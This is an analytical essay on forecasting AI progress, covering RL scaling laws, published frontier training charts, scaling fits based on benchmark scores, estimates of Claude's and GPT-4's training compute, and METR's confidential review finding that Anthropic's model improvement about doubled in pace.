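Other researchers describe RL with a simpler formula, the log-linear law:

R(C) = R₀ + k log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the score at some reference compute C_ref, and k sets how many points the score gains each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. The formula gives a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The line has no ceiling, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the formula must eventually fail. Its defenders can reply that few training runs get far enough for that to matter.

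Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws. They trained Qwen on mathematics in one run and on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems in another, and fitted both laws to the first 200 steps. Both fits had an average R² above 0.99. They then continued each run to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice that used in the fits.

The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems leveled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts, and the straight line overestimated its later scores by a growing margin. Both runs used the same base model and algorithm, but a modest change in the training data changed which law predicted the scores better. It was impossible to tell from the fits, which were almost perfect, which law that would be.

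Up to about twice the compute, predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average across tests, but unreliable for coding and planning. Prediction was harder here than for ScaleRL because the tests included subjects the model had not trained on. However, the results come from only two runs of one model.

The two laws agree closely at first because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues derive this from a simplified model in which RL mainly teaches a language model to choose a valid strategy more often. In that model, both formulas match the true curve with an error below 1 percent if the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises by no more than 30 percentage points over the fitted stretch. A high R² over a short stretch is therefore almost guaranteed and is very little help in predicting what happens beyond it.

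A made-up example shows how quickly the forecasts diverge. Suppose the pass rate starts at R₀ = 0.2, the ceiling is A = 0.8 and B = 1. At C_mid, the pass rate is 0.5 and the curve's slope is (A − R₀)B/4, or 0.15 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The tangent at that point is 0.5 + 0.15 ln(C/C_mid). The last column adds another S-shaped curve, with a ceiling of 1.0, B = 0.89 and a midpoint of 1.72 C_mid.

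| RL compute, relative to C_mid | S-curve with ceiling 0.8 | Log-linear law | S-curve with ceiling 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 1.19 | 0.979 |

At twice C_mid, the first two forecasts differ by less than half a percentage point, too little for any experiment to detect. The log-linear law crosses the 0.8 ceiling at 7.4 times C_mid. At 10 times, the two forecasts differ by 10 points, and at 100 times the log-linear law predicts an impossible pass rate of 119 percent.

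Choosing the S-shaped formula doesn't solve the problem either. The two S-curves stay within about half a point of each other from one-eighth of C_mid to C_mid, yet they end up almost 20 points apart. A researcher with data only from that range could not tell whether the model would eventually solve 80 percent of the problems or all of them. The ceiling can be estimated only once the curve has started to bend, and by then much of the gain has already happened.

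### What frontier developers have shown

Frontier developers probably have far better data on the gains from reinforcement learning than anyone else, but they have published only a handful of charts. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* calls their approach, predicting the path of the learning curve, "a poorly kept secret" that is still hard to copy.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows two plots of the reasoning model o1's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and one against the compute used to think about each answer. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes with the numbers removed. According to the caption, performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord worked out that each plot covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute, and a later version of the plots with relative numbers confirmed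 this.

OpenAI (2025) wrote that RL for o3 follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that the company had used ten times more training compute than before. A chart in the launch video showed o1 and o3 on one curve. Ord reads it as showing that AIME accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 points on the original o1 chart. This is fairly good evidence that the trend continued from one model to the next. But another tenfold increase beyond the end of the chart would take the score to 104 percent at the same slope, so the slope had to fall before then. AIME could no longer show whether RL was still working as well as before, and Ord knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark.

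Meta's published charts for Muse Spark, a model from April 2026, show log-linear growth in the share of training problems solved at the first attempt and in the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Another chart shows rising accuracy on held-out tasks that Meta doesn't name. Meta describes the gains as "smooth, predictable", but shows no prediction made in advance.

Meta also measures RL compute only in training steps, but a step takes roughly twice the compute when the model writes answers twice as long. Meta reports that on some tests Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again. So a trend that is linear in steps might not be linear in compute.

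| Published chart | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 (2024) | AIME accuracy over a hundredfold increase in RL compute | Compute in FLOP, other tests |
| OpenAI, o1 and o3 (2025) | AIME accuracy over a 10,000-fold increase | Compute in FLOP, other tests |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | RL compute roughly equal to pretraining compute | Scores at different amounts of RL compute |
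| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Accuracy on training problems and a held-out set | Compute per step, the name of the held-out set |

Anthropic has offered only a statement. Amodei told Patel that other companies had reported log-linear gains on mathematics contests, that Anthropic saw the same on "a wide variety of RL tasks", and that RL scales as pretraining did. This is useful testimony from someone who has seen the curves, and it suggests that the trend isn't limited to AIME. But a log-linear gain could be 15 points per tenfold increase in compute or only 3, and the resulting forecasts would be very different.

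According to Fortune (2026), Meta describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder" in which each generation validates the last. If Meta published a forecast of how much RL would improve its next model, and later the actual improvement, outsiders could test the forecast across generations, which neither ScaleRL nor any of these charts lets them do.

### Is RL an inefficient use of compute?

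Ord used OpenAI's charts to argue that RL will soon stop producing worthwhile gains. On the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in thinking compute raises AIME accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Each order of magnitude of RL compute therefore adds about half as much accuracy, so it takes about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute to match a hundredfold increase in thinking compute.

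Later models fit this ratio. OpenAI used about ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Ord's rule predicts a threefold reduction, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, although Ord could only guess how much RL compute OpenAI had used for it.

Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more thinking compute. By the rule above, achieving the same gain through RL would take a million times more RL compute. This calculation is rough, and one of the two estimates comes from work on board games.

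The return may be poor because RL gives a model very little information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it may write more than 10,000 tokens and receive a single result, which carries at most one bit. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining. The amount of information can't fully explain the return, because some bits are more useful than others. The result of an attempt bears directly on solving problems, unlike most of what a model learns from a page of text, and OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with the little information that RL provides.

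RL was still a bargain at first because developers used so little of it. The cost of ten times more RL depends on how much a company already does:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Growth in total training compute from ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.09 times |
| 10 percent | 1.8 times |
| 100 percent | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 percent | 9.2 times |

xAI's chart suggests that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one or two more jumps would exhaust cheap RL. OpenAI's charts don't show which row applied to o3, because they have no absolute scale and no figure for pretraining. With that one number, a forecaster could have worked out how many more tenfold increases OpenAI could afford.

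Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more thinking often improves results more than additional RL does, for tasks that a model can solve at all. But it advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord read slopes off a few points on axes without numbers.

Its stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. When Khatri and colleagues compared recipes, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, an older method, though their comparison used much less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of the budget. Ord's largest number is very sensitive to the slope. If the RL slope doubled, the same gain would take half as many orders of magnitude of compute, so a million-fold increase would shrink to a thousandfold one.

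ScaleRL gives only limited support to the optimistic side, though, because its curves level off. A steeper curve reaches its ceiling sooner, and after that more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer raises the ceiling. Developers can raise it with a better base model, and they can start new curves by adding new kinds of tasks. Epoch AI thinks much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying RL beyond mathematics and coding. A forecast based on one exam would miss gains on those other tasks.

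The two sides also disagree about the cost of longer thinking, which developers pay every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Falling prices weaken Ord's claim about the lasting burden on users, but they don't make RL more efficient.

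Part of Ord's conclusion now looks wrong. He wrote that pretraining had stalled and that longer thinking was the only remaining way to turn compute into better performance, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly a few months later. Because a better base model can also raise the maximum performance that RL can reach, the old slopes may understate what the next round of RL can add.

His point about costs is better supported. Epoch AI had similarly concluded from the jump between o1 and o3 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon make up most of a training budget and could then grow only as fast as the budget, about fourfold a year. At the slope shown in OpenAI's AIME charts, fourfold growth would add about 9 points a year, compared with 15 or 16 points every few months at the earlier pace.

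## Forecasting from released models and estimated compute

Finally, a public forecast assumes that outsiders know how much compute frontier developers use. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude. Most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some had taken much less.

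Forecasters have tried both estimating the missing compute figures, which introduces error, and working from the public benchmark scores of released models.

### Benchmark scores in place of compute

Training a series of models of increasing size is expensive, and most open model families come in only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted "observational scaling laws" to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, without training any models themselves.

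Their first step reduces the eight scores to a few underlying capabilities. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component explains nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97 percent. The first is a kind of general ability, with a positive weight on every benchmark, from 0.55 for school mathematics problems down to 0.08 for a test of truthfulness. The second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third emphasizes programming.

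The next step relates a capability S to training compute C, separately for each family:

S = θ log₁₀(C) + ν

Each model family has its own slope θ and constant ν, which describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into capability. For the first component, the line fits the models within each family with an R² above 0.9.

The fitted lines for Meta's Llama and Llama 2 show how model families can differ. With x as the logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, Llama's line is 0.38x − 0.64 and Llama 2's is 0.52x − 0.92. At 10²³ FLOP, x is 2 and both lines give 0.12. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Llama 2's line gives 0.64, a value Llama's line reaches only at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 2's compute-efficiency multiplier relative to Llama therefore grows from 1 to 2.3 over a tenfold increase in compute. The 2.3 is rough because each line is based on a handful of models, but it is a reason not to assume that one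 company's advantage over another stays constant.

The last step predicts a harder task from the capabilities:

σ⁻¹(E) = β · S + α

Here E is the error rate on the hard task, S now stands for several capabilities, β weights them, and σ⁻¹ turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. All model families share β and α, so a forecaster can fit them to many models at once. Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, on tasks that take many actions. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they also predicted several abilities that other researchers had thought appeared suddenly.

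The method didn't need GPT-4's undisclosed compute because the formula used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. This makes it a good way to find out what else a released model can do. But an unreleased model has no scores, so a forecaster has to calculate S from the developer's θ, ν and C. To estimate θ and ν, the forecaster also needs compute figures for the developer's earlier models.

### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

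Models with the same pretraining compute can get very different scores, because some have had much better post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the best score realistically attainable at each level of compute, using about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and more than 2,000 new ones.

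For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped boundary that should have 98 percent of models on or below it:

q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fit weights a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data. Leaving out the top 2 percent keeps a few outliers from determining where that edge is.

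| Benchmark | Estimated attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83 percent |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 70 percent |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 56 percent |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 54 percent |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54 percent |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42 percent |

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted a boundary to each of the first three, and tested it on models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. The mathematics boundary kept rising, as did the instruction-following boundary to a lesser extent.

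Two points is a looser standard than it sounds, because a boundary drawn so high that no new model reached it would be off by exactly 2 points and would pass. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute clearly helps, but much of the apparent stability comes from the fact that nearly every model falls below the boundary.

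The more serious limitation for forecasting the frontier is that these tests cover newer models but not higher levels of compute. To avoid extrapolating, the researchers compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both covered. The boundary also accounts only for pretraining compute, although reinforcement learning (RL) now takes a large share of some developers' budgets.

The paper suggests which benchmarks forecasters can trust. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, so post-training has little left to add. They fall far short of it on hard mathematics, where the boundary can go out of date within months because it moves whenever someone finds a better post-training method. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe would show up as more models than expected above the old boundary, but a forecaster would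 see this only after those models had come out.

### Extending the line on the capabilities index

The simplest method is to plot the best score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against time and extend the line. This method doesn't use compute figures.

Extending a straight line through two earlier frontier scores would have worked well for the first half of 2026. In Epoch AI's frontier table, the best model as of June 10, 2025 scored 147.5, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released on December 11, scored 155.1. A line through those two points rises by 15.0 points per year. The next table extends it to the dates on which later models took the lead.

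| Model | Release date | Score on the extended line | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 157.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 160.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 |

No forecast misses by more than 1.2 points, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Because this is a reconstruction, the starting point could be chosen with the results already known. Still, the method only requires extending a straight line, and no method based on loss and compute has as good a public record for frontier models.

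A forecast of 162.5 is much harder to interpret, because sensible choices of benchmarks and fitting method can produce different scores. Anthropic's internal version of the index agrees with Epoch AI's on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, but gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 169.9, which is 7 points above Epoch AI's. Anthropic's index therefore rose 23 percent faster between the two models, and the 7-point gap equals half a year of progress on the extended line.

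Translating the index into practical abilities adds a larger error. Some forecasters convert ECI scores into METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about real work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was to be expected because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, but a factor of 33 means a converted horizon of 33 hours where the company's figure is one hour.

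### When the line bends

Extending the line assumes that the pace of progress won't change, but it did in 2024. nostalgebraist puts the break in mid-to-late 2024 and says the slope roughly doubled. If the slope is 15 points per year now, it was about 7.5 before. A forecast that extended the old line from the break would have been about 7.5 points too low after one year and 15 points too low after two.

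That forecaster would also have had little warning. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, so the most recent data showed no progress at the frontier. OpenAI's pretraining loss was also nearly flat from 2023 to 2025. The date of the break is still uncertain. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI places the start of the faster trend in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

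Epoch AI later tested whether progress had sped up by fitting several kinds of curve to past scores and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures, including ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate straight lines predicted best across the three. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be, because developers train for the kinds of tasks that all three contain.

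A second break, the doubling of Anthropic's pace in late 2025, matters more for forecasts made now. It also appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist argues that each company sped up only once, so the two doublings don't mean that the frontier is moving four times as fast as it did in 2023. Anthropic had started from a slightly higher pace, so its speedup let it catch up with OpenAI and take the lead.

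The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If each company gets one speedup from learning to do large-scale RL for reasoning, the frontier should keep rising at roughly Anthropic's new pace until something else changes. If the second break is the start of AI speeding up its own development, a third and a fourth may follow. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, since agents were too weak then, and asks why a second break of the same size should need a new explanation. This is a good argument against counting the same event twice, but a weaker one about causes, because speedups of similar size can have different causes and nostalgebraist describes the data as sparse and noisy.

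*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows how sparse the data are by redrawing METR's chart of Anthropic's scores several times with different models included. One version fits the points quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump raises every later forecast by the same amount, whereas a steeper slope adds more each year, and a few releases aren't enough to tell the two apart.

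The slope of a frontier line can also change when no company has changed its pace. Suppose one company is at 150 and gains 10 points a year, while another is at 145 and gains 15. The frontier rises by 10 points in the first year. By then the second company has caught up, and the frontier rises by 15 points a year from then on. Plotting each company separately is useful because it would show the change in advance.

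### A forecast of GPT-4 from guessed compute

In early 2023, a writer on LessWrong tried to forecast GPT-4 using public scaling laws and a guess at its compute. The writer assumed that 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips ran for one to six months, each doing 160 trillion useful operations per second. The resulting estimate had a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a 50% chance of falling between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴.

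The forecaster then assumed a model with 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 wouldn't be much bigger than GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula turned these numbers into a loss:

L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873

A straight line fitted to the losses and scores of five earlier models converted the loss into a predicted score of 78.9 percent on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. That would have been a new record. GPT-4 actually scored 86.4 percent, according to OpenAI's technical report.

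Nearly all of the forecast's error came from assuming too little compute. Epoch AI has since estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the 6ND estimate for the assumed model and well above the forecaster's middle range. If parameters and tokens both grow by the square root of five, the loss falls to 1.834, and the same straight line gives an MMLU score of about 87 percent. One of the readers said at the time that OpenAI might have more than 15,000 chips.

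Some of that accuracy is luck. The line misses GPT-3, one of the five models it was fitted to, by almost 9 points. Gopher has nearly the same calculated loss as GPT-3 but scored 16 points higher. The formula also used flawed constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected a year later, and the new compute figure is another outside estimate. Still, GPT-4 came from a period when developers got most of their gains from larger pretraining runs, and a public formula with roughly the right compute predicted its score well.

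Other parts of the forecast relied on hints and past patterns. The forecaster correctly expected GPT-4 to handle 8,192 tokens of context, twice as many as the latest GPT-3 models, but expected it to read only text, when it could also take images.

### How much compute the Claude models used

The GPT-4 forecaster guessed too low, but outsiders have tended to guess too high for Anthropic's models. In early 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor, added a correction to an article after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the correction.

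McCandlish's statement came almost two years later and covered "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan repeated it the same day. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. The limit therefore applies to all training, including RL, and the pretraining runs were smaller still.

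Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates, replied to backslashN with a revision. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess had to fit the price of using the models, a plausible profit margin for Anthropic and an assumption about how fully the company uses its chips.

| Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4 models | Before the statement | After it |
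|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute, from 6ND | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Computing power, in Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The estimate fell by a factor of four although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. If a developer trains on r tokens per parameter, then D = rN, and the rule for compute becomes:

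C = 6N × rN = 6rN²

An error in model size counts twice. Here the smaller model accounts for a factor of 2.1 and the lower token ratio for a factor of 2. The estimated number of chips fell by only half because Nesov now also thinks that Anthropic trained with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers, and the chips do about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Tracking Anthropic's hardware would therefore have led to a smaller error than tracking its FLOP.

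The word "most" allows exceptions, which may include the models forecasters care about. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov expects Anthropic's next, larger model to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10²⁷. The correction may therefore apply mainly to mid-sized models, and nobody outside the company can check it for any model.

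Anthropic had some reason to make the claim, since it flatters the company's researchers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said publicly that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, while admitting that it can't see their figures. But he also used the claim to argue that regulators should lower their compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company that wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to make that argument, so the claim is probably true.

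### What a fivefold error does to a forecast

A model's score shows what its compute and its recipe achieved together. If m is the recipe's compute-efficiency multiplier over a public recipe, the model performs like a public one trained with

E = m × C

The score determines E, so overestimating C by any factor means underestimating m by the same factor, and vice versa. Suppose a model performs as well as the public recipe would with 10²⁷ FLOP. An outsider who thinks it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will conclude that the private recipe is twice as efficient as the public one. If it really took 10²⁶ FLOP, the private recipe is ten times as efficient.

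That need not spoil a forecast. If the outsider makes the same fivefold error for every model, compute still appears to grow at the right rate, and so does the efficiency of the recipe. The damage comes when the error is new. Suppose that the company's model from a year earlier had an E of 5 × 10²⁵, and that everybody knows it took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. E has then grown 20-fold in a year, and the outsider and the company explain the growth differently:

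| | Outsider's view | True figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute over the past year | 20 times | 4 times |
| Growth in recipe efficiency over the past year | None | 5 times |
| Growth in E next year, if compute grows 4 times | 4 times | 20 times, if the recipe gains repeat |
| Change in reducible loss next year (C4 exponent) | −22 percent | −41 percent |

The fourfold growth in the third row is realistic for Anthropic. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. This spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so the largest training run may grow faster or more slowly than the budget.

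An outsider who extrapolates only the growth in compute and misses progress in the recipe will underestimate E by a factor of 5 after one year and 25 after two. If compute grows fourfold a year, the first year's error equals 14 months of compute growth. The "secret sauce" regression is open to the same error.

Overestimating a company's compute also makes the end of scaling look closer than it is. If the largest run that anyone could pay for were 10²⁸ FLOP, a company at 5 × 10²⁶ could increase its compute 20 times before reaching that limit, which would take a little over two years at fourfold growth per year. A company at 10²⁶ could increase its compute 100 times, which would take over three years.

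The error has the opposite effect when a forecaster takes the loss directly from a public curve without checking it against a known score. Putting too much compute into L(C) gives a loss that is too low. An inflated estimate can therefore make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how the forecaster uses it, which isn't always clear from published forecasts.

The fivefold recipe gain in the table may not repeat, either. If it came from a backlog of ideas that the company had finally put to use, next year's growth could be much closer to fourfold than to twentyfold. McCandlish, by contrast, thinks capabilities could advance even faster as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家.

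## Outside reviewers with access to private data

A developer that won't publish its internal results can show them to an outside reviewer, who studies them in confidence and publishes a judgment. Readers still can't see most of the evidence. METR has reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. Its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on many of the figures that public forecasters lack.

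### From assurances to data

In some earlier reviews, METR had to take a developer's word for important facts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" with statements about the model and its training. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later said the redactions in the public version covered details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers could not tell exactly what OpenAI had assured METR of.

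An assurance can cover facts that tests of the finished model can't reveal, such as whether a developer used a particular training method. But a reviewer can't recalculate anything from it, and if it is false, probably only an insider could show that.

By September 2026, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic was supplying much more: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

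Better access also lets a reviewer judge the evidence separately from the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but found the argument inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a no.

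### What METR saw at Anthropic

The November assessment was much larger. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes measurements of pretraining and RL, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR therefore saw at least one scaling forecast before the outcome was known.

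Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to. METR's analysis of those models depended on scores that Anthropic had measured.

Access to private data revealed at least one detail missing from Anthropic's public risk report in August. According to Brinsa, the public report described a significant speedup from AI that was still less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to the twofold limit.

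The limit mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speedup as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### The estimate of a twofold acceleration

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

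The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated internal models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts them on the same timeline as released models. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

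When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A forecaster would need to know which is right, because only the first would make the 1.9 figure an overestimate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This may be the assessment's most useful finding for forecasters, since outsiders can only guess at Anthropic's compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute used to grow fourfold a year and better training recipes contributed another factor of three, for a combined twelvefold growth. If AECI rises with the logarithm of that combined effect, doubling AECI's pace would require the combined effect to grow by a factor of 12², or 144,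 each year. Compute still supplies a factor of four, so recipes would have to supply 36. If AECI's pace rose by a factor of only 1.4, recipes would have to supply about 8. A public scaling law that assumes a fixed recipe would miss all the growth from recipes, but the range is too wide to say how large that growth is.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but stresses that this estimate is subjective. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those polls little weight. Training runs don't get shorter when employees work faster, and the extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

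### What readers can infer from a redacted report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster.

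A reader who can't check the evidence has to judge how likely METR would be to reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that progress has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 70 percent of the time if it had happened and 20 percent if it had not. A report of a doubling should then raise the reader's estimate to 60 percent (0.21/(0.21 + 0.14)). If METR would report a doubling half the time when it had not happened, the estimate should rise only to about 38 percent.

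METR's record is too short to show how often it is wrong, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Mowshowitz says the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and its conclusion was less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own public statement. Both facts make it less likely that METR just found what it, or Anthropic, wanted.

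METR depends on companies' goodwill. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for strong working relationships influenced the project's design, including a "silent exit option" for companies that wanted to drop out. The completed reviews may therefore cover the companies with the least to hide.

Even a redacted report can support a conclusion about policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. The threshold is met when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra notes that earlier the same week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may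 imminently meet" the threshold.

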